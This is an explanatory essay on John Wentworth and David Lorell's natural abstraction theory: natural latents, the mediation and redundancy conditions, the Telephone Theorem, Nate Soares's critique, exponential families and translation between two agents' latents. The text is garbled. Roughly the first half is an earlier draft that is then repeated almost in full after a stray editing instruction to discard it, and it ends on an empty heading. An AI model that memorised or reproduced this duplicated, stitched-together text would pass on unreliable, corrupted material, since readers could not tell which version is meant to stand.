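# Natural abstractions: whether compact summaries exist, and whether limited agents can find them

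## What natural abstractions are, and what finding one involves

A sealed box of gas at equilibrium holds trillions upon trillions of molecules, but someone who wants to predict the gas at the right end from the gas at the left end needs only the temperature. She can measure it at either end and get nearly the same figure, and once she knows it, more detail about the molecules on the left won't improve her predictions about those on the right. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so after a short time only the conserved quantities (total energy, number of molecules and size of the box) still help her predict. If a piston can squeeze the gas, or some of it can leak, the summary grows slightly. *Natural Latents The Concepts*, a plain-language introduction to the theory, lists temperature, pressure and number density for that case, and the ideal gas law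 gives any one of these from the other two.

A natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at and use. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), uses the gas as his standard example. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his yearly statement of research plans, he stresses that the summary is a property of the gas, so it is the right one for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world resembles the gas in this respect, and that many kinds of mind therefore settle on the same summaries.

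Wentworth started a project to test the hypothesis in 2021, and later worked out much of the mathematics with David Lorell. At the outset he split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people already use in everyday thought and language.
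- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims, so testing them means simulating or measuring real systems. Wentworth thought of convergence as closer to mathematics, a matter of proving which learners end up with which summaries, though he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems were worth proving. He described the hypothesis as a whole as mainly empirical.

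Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt another. Traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by imagining a reference island off to one side and following its bearing against the stars. Anthropologists who had grown up with bird's-eye charts found this method very hard to understand. Both summaries of the sea work, which supports abstractability but counts against a strong form of convergence. The hypothesis does allow minds to have different sets of concepts. People on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow, and the claim is only that if they do meet snow, they will form much the same concept as everyone else.

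It is less clear how many kinds of mind "a wide variety" covers. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet address this explicitly. The later theorems concern two agents who reason probabilistically and already agree in their predictions about the data. They don't cover how the agents arrived at those predictions, or how many observations and how much computing they needed.

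### The basic terms

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the loose idea of a summary with two conditions, which are easiest to explain with a die.

Suppose somebody rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. Call the first 500 rolls X1 and the other 500 X2. X1 and X2 are chunks, meaning separate pieces of observed data. The bias, meaning the odds of each of the six faces, is a latent variable, or latent. Nobody observes it directly, but it explains what the rolls have in common.

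Suppose X1 contains 150 sixes, where a fair die would give about 83. An observer who sees this will expect roughly 150 sixes in X2 as well, so for her the two chunks are not independent. Once she knows the die's exact odds, she can learn nothing more about X2 from X1, because any remaining difference between the chunks is due to chance. Mediation means that the chunks are independent once the observer knows the latent, which here is the die's odds.

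Redundancy means that each chunk alone determines the latent, exactly or nearly. With 500 rolls, the share of sixes is typically within about two percentage points of the true odds, so either half gives roughly the same estimate. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are the die's bias, for two halves of the rolls, and temperature, for well-separated regions of a gas.

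A finite batch of rolls determines the bias only roughly. An observer could round the bias off to "favours six" or "doesn't", and the two halves would then nearly always agree on the rounded value. But mediation would fail, because X1 would still contain information about how strongly the die favours six, and that information bears on X2. If she keeps the exact bias, mediation is exact but redundancy is only approximate. Most interesting cases are approximate in this way, and Wentworth and Lorell measure how far each condition fails in bits, as an approximation error written ε.

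In information theory, entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine an uncertain quantity: one bit for a fair coin, about 2.6 for a fair die, and zero for a coin with two heads. The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. X1 and X2 have some mutual information while the observer doesn't know the bias and none after she learns it, so the bias mediates between them. The error in redundancy is the entropy that remains in the latent after someone has seen a single chunk.

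A Bayes net is a diagram with an arrow for each direct dependence between variables. It represents a way to factor the joint probability into one term per variable. For the die, arrows run from the bias to X1 and from the bias to X2, so P[bias, X1, X2] = P[bias] · P[X1 | bias] · P[X2 | bias].

Two more terms describe how hard a problem is for a computer to solve. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is #P-hard (read "sharp P") if it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any such problem. Adding up probabilities over a great many possibilities is often #P-hard. Nobody has proved that fast methods for NP-hard and #P-hard problems are impossible, but few computer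 scientists expect any to exist. Both terms describe a problem's worst cases, and many individual cases can still be easy.

### Five questions

Someone who claims that a natural abstraction "can be found" could mean several different things. It helps to pull them apart and to keep them in a fixed order, roughly from the least demanding to the most:

1. Does a summary with the right properties exist?
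2. Can anyone write it down compactly?
3. Can anyone compute it from a known distribution in a feasible number of steps?
4. Can anyone learn it from a finite number of samples?
5. Does a given learner learn it? (The learner of most interest is gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's numerical settings little by little in whatever direction reduces its errors.)

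For an ordinary die, the first four answers are all yes, which makes it an easy example. A few hypothetical altered dice show how each answer could be no.

A natural latent does not always exist. *Natural Latents The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of one coin of unknown bias. Redundancy requires that an observer can read the latent off any single flip. A flip is one bit, so the latent can carry at most the information in the first flip. But the first flip itself fails redundancy, because nobody can work it out from the other two. A latent that carries no information also fails, because the flips are correlated and an empty summary does not mediate between them. So there is no natural latent over three flips. Over 1,000 flips of the same coin, split into two halves, an approximate natural latent exists because each chunk contains more data.

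Even if the summary exists, it may be too large to store. The bias of a six-sided die takes five numbers to describe, since the six probabilities add up to one. If the die has 2^100 faces, each with its own unrelated probability, and the batches are long enough to reveal them all, the bias still mediates and is still redundant. The summary therefore still exists, but no computer on Earth could store it. Real cases are less extreme. The general properties of dogs are a natural latent over large random groups of dogs, and they include the consensus dog genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes. Nobody has memorized it, yet people refer to dogs perfectly well. *Natural Latents The Concepts* leaves open why such a latent is useful to someone who does not know its value.

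A compact summary can also be hard to compute. For 1,000 rolls of an ordinary die, a full table of probabilities would have 6^1000 rows, a number with 779 digits, but an observer who knows how the rolls arise can skip the table and count how often each face came up. Other cases have no such shortcut. For example, a machine could pick one of two dice at random, one that favours high numbers and one that favours low, and send out two reports of its choice. Each report is an encrypted message along with the public key used to encrypt it, and the machine makes fresh keys for each report and destroys the private ones. The choice of die is an exact natural latent over the two reports, because each message has only one possible decryption and the reports have nothing else in common. The latent is one bit long, and the distribution is fully known because the machine's program is public, but an observer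 would have to break the cipher to get that bit out of a report.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, part of Wentworth and Lorell's programme, describes how to calculate an approximate natural latent for a known distribution. This latent is provably not much worse than the best one available, so if it is poor, no good one exists. The guarantee doesn't cover how many steps the calculation takes.

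A learner that has only samples faces a further difficulty, because it does not know the distribution. Suppose a factory makes million-sided dice of two kinds. On one kind, a randomly scattered half of the faces come up three times as often as the rest, and on the other kind the two halves swap. Someone with the factory's tables needs only a few dozen rolls to tell which kind of die she has, because she can count how many rolls fall in the listed half. Someone without the tables who learns from a thousand rolls has never seen at least 999,000 of the faces, and cannot tell which half any of those belongs to. Prior knowledge alone makes the computation trivial for the first observer and hopeless for the second.

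Finally, data that would be enough for one method may not be enough for the method in use, and a learner can succeed at its task without acquiring the summary in any recognisable form. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents looking at the same list of numbers. One models them as rolls of a biased die and the other uses a large, complicated neural net, yet whenever they try to set up a bet, they find that they give about the same odds. This agreement does not show that any part of the net represents the die's bias. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gave a stronger example, in which a system encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs, with what looks like pure noise in between, and still behaves optimally. He expected, but had not proved, that shared abstractions require some pressure beyond optimality, such as a preference for strategies that still work after small changes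 in the data.

### Why the gap matters to the programme

People's values are mostly about trees, windows, clothes and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields. If an AI system forms the same concepts, engineers can hope to find them inside it, check what it is thinking about, and specify what they want in its own terms. If it doesn't, it may predict the world very well and still contain nothing that corresponds to "person". Wentworth's hope for alignment depends on AI systems forming these concepts, and so on question 5. A theorem that natural abstractions exist helps by describing what to look for, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network has them.

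The everyday evidence is strongest for human learners. A one-megabyte image has 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting such images into "dog" and "not dog", and identifying the right one by brute force would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. Children need only a handful, so they must start with a short list of candidate concepts, most of which they have picked up just by looking at the world. I find it hard to see how language could work otherwise. But humans have similar brains and surroundings, so this argument leaves open whether a network with a different design and different training data would arrive at the same list.

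People's values are mostly about things like trees, windows, clothes and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields. If an AI system forms the same concepts people do, engineers can hope to find them inside it and use them to specify what they want. Otherwise, it may predict the world very well and still contain nothing that corresponds to "person". Wentworth's hope for alignment therefore depends on what trained systems actually learn. A theorem that natural abstractions exist helps by describing what to look for, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network has learned them.

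The draft above contains a first-person sentence and a repeated paragraph, so please discard it and use this complete version instead.

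## What natural abstractions are, and what finding one involves

A sealed box of gas at equilibrium holds trillions upon trillions of molecules, each with its own position and velocity. To predict the gas at the right end of the box from the gas at the left end, an observer needs only the temperature. She can measure it at either end and get nearly the same figure, and further detail about the molecules on the left will not improve her predictions about those on the right. This is because each collision multiplies her uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so after a short time only the conserved quantities (the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box) are still useful. If a piston can squeeze the gas, or some of it can leak, the summary grows slightly. *Natural Latents The Concepts*, a plain-language introduction to the theory, lists temperature, pressure and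 number density for that case, and the ideal gas law gives any one of these from the other two.

A natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at and use. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), uses the gas as his standard example. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his yearly research plan, he stresses that the summary is a property of the gas, so it is the right one for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world resembles the gas in this respect, and that many kinds of mind therefore settle on the same summaries.

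Wentworth started a project to test the hypothesis in 2021, and later worked out much of the mathematics with David Lorell. At the outset he split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people already use in everyday thought and language.
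- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims, so testing them requires simulating or measuring real systems. Wentworth thought of convergence as closer to mathematics, where the task is to prove which learners end up with which summaries, though he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems were worth proving. He described the overall hypothesis as mainly empirical.

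Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt another. Traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage by imagining a reference island off to one side and following its bearing against the stars. Anthropologists who had grown up with bird's-eye charts found the method very hard to understand. Both summaries of the sea work, which supports abstractability but is evidence against a strong form of convergence. The hypothesis is still compatible with minds having different sets of concepts. People on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow, and the hypothesis is only that if they do encounter snow, they will form much the same concept as everyone else.

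The range of minds that "a wide variety" covers is vaguer. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet address this explicitly. The later theorems concern two agents who reason by probability and already agree in their predictions about the data. The theorems don't cover how the agents arrived at those predictions, or how many observations and how much computing they needed.

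### The basic terms

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the loose idea of a summary with two conditions. Both are easiest to understand through the example of a die.

Suppose somebody rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. Call the first 500 rolls X1 and the other 500 X2. X1 and X2 are chunks, meaning separate pieces of observed data. The bias, meaning the odds of each face, is a latent variable, or latent. Nobody observes it directly, but it explains what the rolls have in common.

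If an observer sees 150 sixes in X1, where a fair die would give about 83, she will expect about 150 in X2 as well, so for her the two chunks are not independent. Once she knows the die's exact odds, she can learn nothing more about X2 from X1, because any remaining difference between the batches is luck. This property, that the chunks are independent once the observer knows the latent, is called mediation.

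Redundancy means that each chunk alone determines the latent, exactly or nearly. With 500 rolls, the share of sixes typically lands within about two percentage points of the true probability, so an observer gets roughly the same estimate from either half. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include the bias of a die, where the chunks are two halves of the rolls, and the temperature of a gas, where the chunks are well-separated regions.

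Each half of the rolls determines the bias only roughly, because no finite number of rolls fixes it exactly. An observer could round the bias to "favours six" or "doesn't", and the two halves would then nearly always agree on the rounded value. But mediation would fail, because X1 would still contain information about how strongly the die favours six, which helps predict X2. If she keeps every decimal, mediation is exact but redundancy is only approximate. Most interesting cases are approximate in this way, and Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far each condition fails, as an approximation error ε.

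Entropy, which is measured in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine an uncertain quantity. It is one bit for a fair coin, about 2.6 bits for a fair die, and zero for a coin with two heads. The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. X1 and X2 have some mutual information while the observer doesn't know the bias and none once she learns it, so the bias mediates between them. The redundancy error is the entropy left in the latent after someone sees a single chunk.

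A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with an arrow for each direct dependence between them. It represents a way of factoring their joint probability into one term per variable. For the die, arrows run from the bias to X1 and X2, so P[bias, X1, X2] = P[bias] · P[X1 | bias] · P[X2 | bias].

Two more terms describe how hard a problem is to compute. A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is #P-hard (read "sharp P") if it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any such problem. Adding up probabilities over many possibilities is often #P-hard. Nobody has proved that these hard problems have no fast methods, though few computer scientists expect any to exist. Both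 terms describe a problem's worst cases, and many individual cases can still be easy.

### Five questions

Someone who claims that an agent can find a natural abstraction could mean several different things. It helps to pull them apart and to keep them in a fixed order, roughly from the least demanding to the most:

1. Does a summary with the right properties exist?
2. Can anyone write it down compactly?
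3. Can anyone compute it from a known distribution in a feasible number of steps?
4. Can anyone learn it from a finite number of samples?
5. Does a given learner learn it? (The learner of most interest is gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's numerical settings little by little in whatever direction reduces its errors.)

The ordinary die is an easy example because the answers on existence, compactness, computing and samples are all yes. A few hypothetical altered dice show how a yes on one question can be followed by a no on the next.

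A natural latent does not always exist. *Natural Latents The Concepts* works through three flips of one coin of unknown bias. Redundancy requires that an observer can read the latent off any single flip. A flip is one bit, so the latent can carry at most the information in the first flip. But the first flip can't be worked out from the other two, so it fails redundancy. A latent that carries no information also fails, because the flips are correlated and an empty summary does not mediate between them. Three flips therefore have no natural latent. If the same coin is flipped 1,000 times and the flips are split into two halves, an approximate natural latent does exist, because each chunk contains much more data.

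A summary can exist and still be too large to store. The bias of a six-sided die takes five numbers to describe, since the six probabilities add up to one. If the die had 2^100 faces, each with its own unrelated probability, and the batches were long enough to reveal them all, the bias would still mediate and still be redundant. The summary would therefore still exist, but no computer on Earth could store it. Real cases have a milder version of this problem. The general properties of dogs are a natural latent over large random groups of dogs, and they include the consensus dog genome, about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody has memorized. People refer to dogs perfectly well without it, and *Natural Latents The Concepts* lists as an open question why such a latent is useful to someone who does not know its value.

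A compact summary can also be hard to compute. For an ordinary die, a full table of probabilities for 1,000 rolls would have 6^1000 rows, a number with 779 digits, but an observer who knows how the rolls arise can skip the table and count how often each face came up. Encryption can remove this kind of shortcut. A machine picks one of two dice at random, one that favours high numbers and one that favours low, and sends out two reports of its choice. Each report is an encrypted message with its public key. The machine makes fresh keys for each report and destroys the private ones. The choice of die is one bit long, and it is an exact natural latent over the two reports because each message has only one possible decryption and the reports have nothing else in common. The machine's program is public, so everyone knows the distribution, but an observer would have to break the cipher to get that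 bit out of a report.

For a known distribution, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to calculate an approximate natural latent that is provably not much worse than the best one available. If that latent is poor, no good one exists. The guarantee covers the quality of the latent, but not the number of steps needed to calculate it.

Learning from samples is harder still, because the learner isn't given the distribution. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of million-sided dice. On one kind, a random half of the faces come up three times as often as the rest, and on the other kind the two halves swap. Someone with the factory's list of which faces are in each half can tell which kind of die she has after a few dozen rolls, by counting how many land in each half. Someone without the list who learns from a thousand rolls won't have seen at least 999,000 of the faces, and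 can't tell which half any of those belong to.

Finally, data that would be enough for some method need not be enough for the method actually in use, and a learner can succeed at its task without acquiring the summary in any recognisable form. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents looking at the same list of numbers, one modelling them as rolls of a biased die and the other using a big, complicated neural net. Whenever they try to set up a bet, they find that they give about the same odds, but this does not show that anything in the net corresponds to the bias. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gave a more extreme example, in which a system behaves optimally while encrypting everything on the way in, decrypting it on the way out and having what looks like pure noise in between. He expected, but had no proof, that optimality alone does not produce shared abstractions and that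 some further pressure is needed, such as selection for strategies that still work after small changes in the data.

### Why the gap matters to the programme

People's values are mostly about trees, windows, clothes and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields. If an AI system forms the same concepts, engineers can hope to find them inside it and use them to specify what they want. Otherwise, it may predict the world very well without containing anything that corresponds to "person". Wentworth's hope for alignment therefore depends on whether trained systems actually learn these concepts. A theorem that natural abstractions exist helps by describing what to look for, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network has learned them.

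The everyday evidence is strongest for human learners. A one-megabyte image has 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting such images into "dog" and "not dog", and picking one by brute force would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. Children need only a handful, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts, most of which they learned just by looking at the world. It is hard to see how language could work otherwise. But humans have similar brains and surroundings, and a network with a different design and different data might not arrive at the same list.

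Wentworth and Lorell see ample evidence that modern neural nets largely converge on common internal representations, and cite the success of merging separately tuned models into one. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes more cautiously that most results point to some convergence, some of the time, between models trained for similar tasks, and that how far it extends is unclear. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth separates the study of which physical properties make an abstraction natural from the study of how patterns in the data end up inside a trained net. He counts natural latents as a major foothold in the first and calls the second "much more wide open".

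## What the theorems prove and what they assume

The theorems are almost entirely about which physical properties make an abstraction natural. The earliest important one is the Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth published in 2021 and named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

### The Telephone Theorem

If the message in a game of telephone is yes or no, and each player mishears it one time in a hundred, it is still right about 91 per cent of the time after ten whispers. After a hundred whispers it is right 57 per cent of the time, and after five hundred it is almost no better than a coin toss. But if the players always whisper in the language they heard, and never mistake it, the last player knows which language the first one spoke, however long the line is.

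Wentworth's version replaces the players with nested boundaries, such as a series of imaginary surfaces around a toaster, each enclosing the one before. Physics is local, so heat from the toaster can reach the second surface only by crossing the first. If M0 is the toaster's state and M1, M2, M3 and so on are the states of the air at successive surfaces, then each state depends on the toaster only through the state before it. The boundaries can also be moments in time. For a sealed box of gas, M0, M1 and M2 can be successive snapshots of all the molecules.

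The argument starts from the mutual information between M0 and Mn. This can't rise from one boundary to the next, because each boundary depends on the toaster only through the one before it. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and far enough out, each extra boundary reduces it very little.

If a step loses no information about M0, then Mn and Mn+1 support the same conclusions about M0. Let f(Mn) be the full list of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give to the toaster's possible states after examining boundary n, and let g(Mn+1) be the corresponding list after examining the next boundary. For such a step, f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) every time. A quantity that takes the same value when computed from either of two parts of a system is a deterministic constraint. Conversely, if each boundary bears on M0 only through such a constraint, the step between them loses nothing. In the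 box of gas, the constraints are conservation laws, since successive snapshots give the same total energy.

Constraints that only approach exactness can carry information forever, so Wentworth's short version, that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, is too strong if taken literally. He gives the exception himself. In his example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, with a small random error in each cut, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. No generation exactly matches the one before, so the constraint between them is never exact. But each generation has twice as many independent errors to average over, so the average length tends to change less each time. Between the tenth generation and the eleventh, it typically shifts by about one forty-fifth of the error in a single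 cut. Even after infinitely many generations, the average length is still within about one cut's error of the original.

The theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. If every player repeats a whole novel word for word, all of it reaches the end of the line. Wentworth has cited the theorem to support the claim that distant parts of a large system interact through a fairly small summary, but that claim needs a further premise about how thoroughly real systems scramble information. The theorem also gives no rate, so the information could take three boundaries or a trillion to level off. And f is a complete probability distribution over the toaster's microscopic states, which nobody could write down. Wentworth nonetheless expected the theorem to make natural abstractions easier to find, because looking for constraints between neighbouring parts is simpler than computing probabilities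 over long distances.

### Finitely many windows

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, questioned Wentworth at length about this work and published a mostly disappointed review in 2023. He shares the hope behind the programme and had pursued a version of it himself. He looked most closely at a theorem of Wentworth's that is based on redundancy and related to the Telephone Theorem.

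The resampling process starts with infinitely many variables. Each step picks one at random, discards its value, and draws a new value from its distribution given all the others, and the steps continue forever. If a quantity never changes during this process, the variables must store it redundantly, because the other variables are always enough to restore it. Wentworth claimed that, given all such conserved quantities, any finite fact about the system has less and less mutual information with variables further along a list, so these quantities contain what matters at a distance.

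Soares asked whether the theorem works only if there are infinitely many variables, and Wentworth said yes. Soares then built an example in which the mutual information for the infinite system differs from the limit of the mutual information for larger and larger finite systems. Wentworth corrected a sign and agreed. Soares objected that he wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows.

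A coin example shows the problem with finite systems. Take 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the outset. Each resampling step replaces one flip with a new flip predicted from the other 999. Given enough steps, the share of heads can reach any value from 0 to 1, so the process conserves nothing exactly. It would conserve the bias if there were infinitely many flips. The finite process still loses information about the initial share of heads very slowly. The expected share moves about 63 per cent of the way to one half every 500,500 steps, which is about 500 passes through the whole set. A theorem that applied to real coins or windows would have to describe this long period of near-conservation.

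Soares also thought that Wentworth claimed more in English than he had proved. For example, Wentworth said his theorems showed that everyday summaries are estimates of deterministic constraints in the systems around us. Soares wondered whether Wentworth meant such statements only as hunches, accompanied by some suggestive mathematics. Wentworth read a draft of the review and said no. But he had conceded the mathematical points, which leaves the link between the early theorems and ordinary objects as a conjecture.

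In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, described the Telephone Theorem as his main foundation for the previous year and a half and proposed a possible replacement.

### Small summaries and exponential families

A separate line of work concerns the form that a summary takes. In the 1930s Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman independently proved a theorem about independent observations from a distribution with unknown parameters. Suppose some summary of the observations keeps everything they reveal about the parameters, and suppose the summary stays the same length however many observations come in. Then, as long as the parameters don't affect which values are possible, the distribution must have the form

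P[x | θ] = h(x) · exp(w(θ) · G(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, G(x) is the summary, w(θ) is a list of weights, h(x) is a factor that doesn't involve the parameters, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call distributions of this form an exponential family. For rolls of a die, G(x) is the number of times each face came up and the weights are the logarithms of the faces' probabilities. For a small part of a gas, G(x) is the energy and the weight depends on the temperature.

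Wentworth's generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem drops the requirement that the observations be independent and lets them influence one another through a network. If a low-dimensional summary still exists, the whole distribution has the exponential-family form, apart from a few exceptional variables. Wentworth wanted the theorem because it would narrow down what an abstraction can look like. A mind could store a handful of features and weights instead of entire distributions. But the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, and he hoped to find a common physical condition that would imply this.

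Soares questioned this premise. The quantity that makes distant things independent (θ) differs from the summary of the data relevant to it (G), and one can be small while the other is large. Wentworth replied that he had been failing to distinguish them, and called the difference "a great big gap in the current theorems".

The Cauchy distribution, a textbook case, has this gap. It looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so fat that averages of readings never converge. If an instrument's errors follow it, the true value is one number, and the readings are independent once an observer knows it. But the smallest summary that keeps everything the readings reveal about the true value is the full list of readings, in any order. So θ is as small as it could be, while G is as large as the data. An observer who takes the median instead needs only about 23 per cent more readings to do as well as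 with the whole list, which suggests that approximate summaries exist far more often than exact ones. The later theorems allow for approximation from the start.

### When a natural latent exists

Natural latents also avoid Soares's complaint about infinity, because the theorems apply to two finite chunks and come with explicit errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe data using the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the probabilities are right. For mediation, the wrong probabilities treat X1 and X2 as independent given the latent Λ, and the error is the mutual information left between the chunks once Λ is known, written I(X1; X2 | Λ). The redundancy error is still the entropy left in Λ once one chunk is known, written H(Λ | Xj).

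In the exact case, a natural latent exists exactly when some variable Λ satisfies two conditions. Redundancy requires that Λ = f(X1) = g(X2), so Λ is a deterministic constraint between the chunks. Mediation requires the chunks to be independent given Λ. Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose red or black, then draws one card of that colour from each of two packs. The colour is an exact natural latent because it can be read from either card, and once it is known, neither card gives any further information about the other.

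Small disturbances can rule out an exact natural latent. Suppose the dealer draws the second card from the wrong colour one time in a hundred. Then no informative quantity always takes the same value on both cards, so no exact natural latent exists. The colour of the first card still mediates perfectly, and only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it remain once the second card is known. Real cases are like this, so the size of the errors matters more than whether an exact natural latent exists.

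If errors of any size are allowed, an approximate natural latent always exists. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from January 2026, points to candidates that work for any pair of chunks, X1 and X2. An empty summary is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is all the mutual information between the chunks. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known. Either candidate may have a modest error and still tell an observer nothing useful. A natural latent is interesting only when its errors are small compared with the mutual information between the chunks.

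Systems that change at two speeds are a good place to look for natural latents. Suppose a fly is in a house with two rooms and a door between them that hardly ever opens. In an hour the fly could be anywhere in its room, but it will almost certainly be in the same room. The room is an approximate natural latent between the fly's position now and its position in an hour. Wentworth and Lorell give the general case, in which part of a system's state stays fixed over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. Their result resembles the Telephone Theorem, but it applies after a finite time.

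### Mediators determine redundant latents

The central theorem connects two different latents over the same chunks. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Neither has to satisfy both conditions. Then Λ determines Λ′. For two chunks, with errors, the bound is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

The idea is that Λ′ can be determined from either X1 or X2 alone, and X1 and X2 share information only through Λ, so Λ must also determine Λ′. The proof splits H(Λ′ | Λ), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ, into the part that learning X1 would remove and the part that would be left. The part left is at most H(Λ′ | X1). The part removed is at most the information that X1 has about X2 and Λ′ together, given Λ, which is at most the mediation error plus H(Λ′ | X2).

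Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem for any number of chunks by manipulating Bayes nets, using rules that track the errors. One of these, the Frankenstein rule, combines two diagrams that a distribution satisfies and that list the variables in a compatible order. The new diagram takes each variable's incoming arrows from either of the two, and its error is at most the sum of theirs. Because errors add up, the proven bounds get worse as the number of chunks grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, they recommend two chunks of 500 rolls rather than 1,000 chunks of one.

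Three results follow almost immediately. A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same chunks therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling (isomorphic), like temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, little entropy remains in either latent once the other is known.

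*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low remaining entropy may or may not imply that a latent is "nearly determined" in other senses. By a standard inequality, if ε bits of entropy remain, the best guess is wrong at most ε/2 of the time. But an accurate guess doesn't guarantee low entropy when a latent has very many values. Suppose a guess is wrong one time in a hundred, and when it is wrong, the truth could be any of 2^100 equally likely alternatives. The remaining entropy is then about 1.08 bits.

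### Carol's coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median.

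To measure "nearly", they compute the entropy that remains in the first median once Carol has seen the second batch. A short program can go through all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts, and the result is 0.058 bits. They check this with a rough estimate. Since 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, the median is in doubt only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. That happens in roughly 6 per cent of cases, with about one bit of doubt in each, which averages to about 0.06 bits.

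The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound is loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one redundancy error should count, and Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough. On the usual bell-curve approximation, the actual entropy of the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, and the two medians disagree about 1.8 per cent of the time.

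Carol's median is a redundant latent but a poor natural latent. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The other 2.9 or so, which are the mediation error, concern how biased the coin is, and a yes-or-no median discards that information. If she instead sorted the first batch's share of heads into fifteen equal bands, the mediation error would drop to about 0.65 bits, but the redundancy error would rise to about 0.67. Wentworth and Lorell don't give these extra figures, but they follow from the same set-up and show the size of the trade-off that came up earlier with rounding the die's bias.

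### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell built the theorems to answer a question about communication between two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the world. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations X1 and X2. Each model has a latent variable that explains all the dependence between X1 and X2, but the two latents may be different. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is?

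Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction is the minimality result, which applies because Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines any natural latent. For the "only if" direction, note that X1 is a mediator, because X1 and X2 are independent once X1 is known. The same is true of X2, so Bob's latent could be a copy of either one. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each chunk alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Both directions also hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met.

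The theorem guarantees only that a function from what Bob stores to Alice's latent exists, whether or not anyone could compute it. Bob can satisfy the theorem's conditions by remembering X1, without forming any concept. Alice's latent is then a function of his memory because it is a function of X1. Bob could also store the colour of the dealer's cards in encrypted form, like the reports from the dice machine, and Alice's "red" would still be a function of what he stores.

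### From stochastic to deterministic latents

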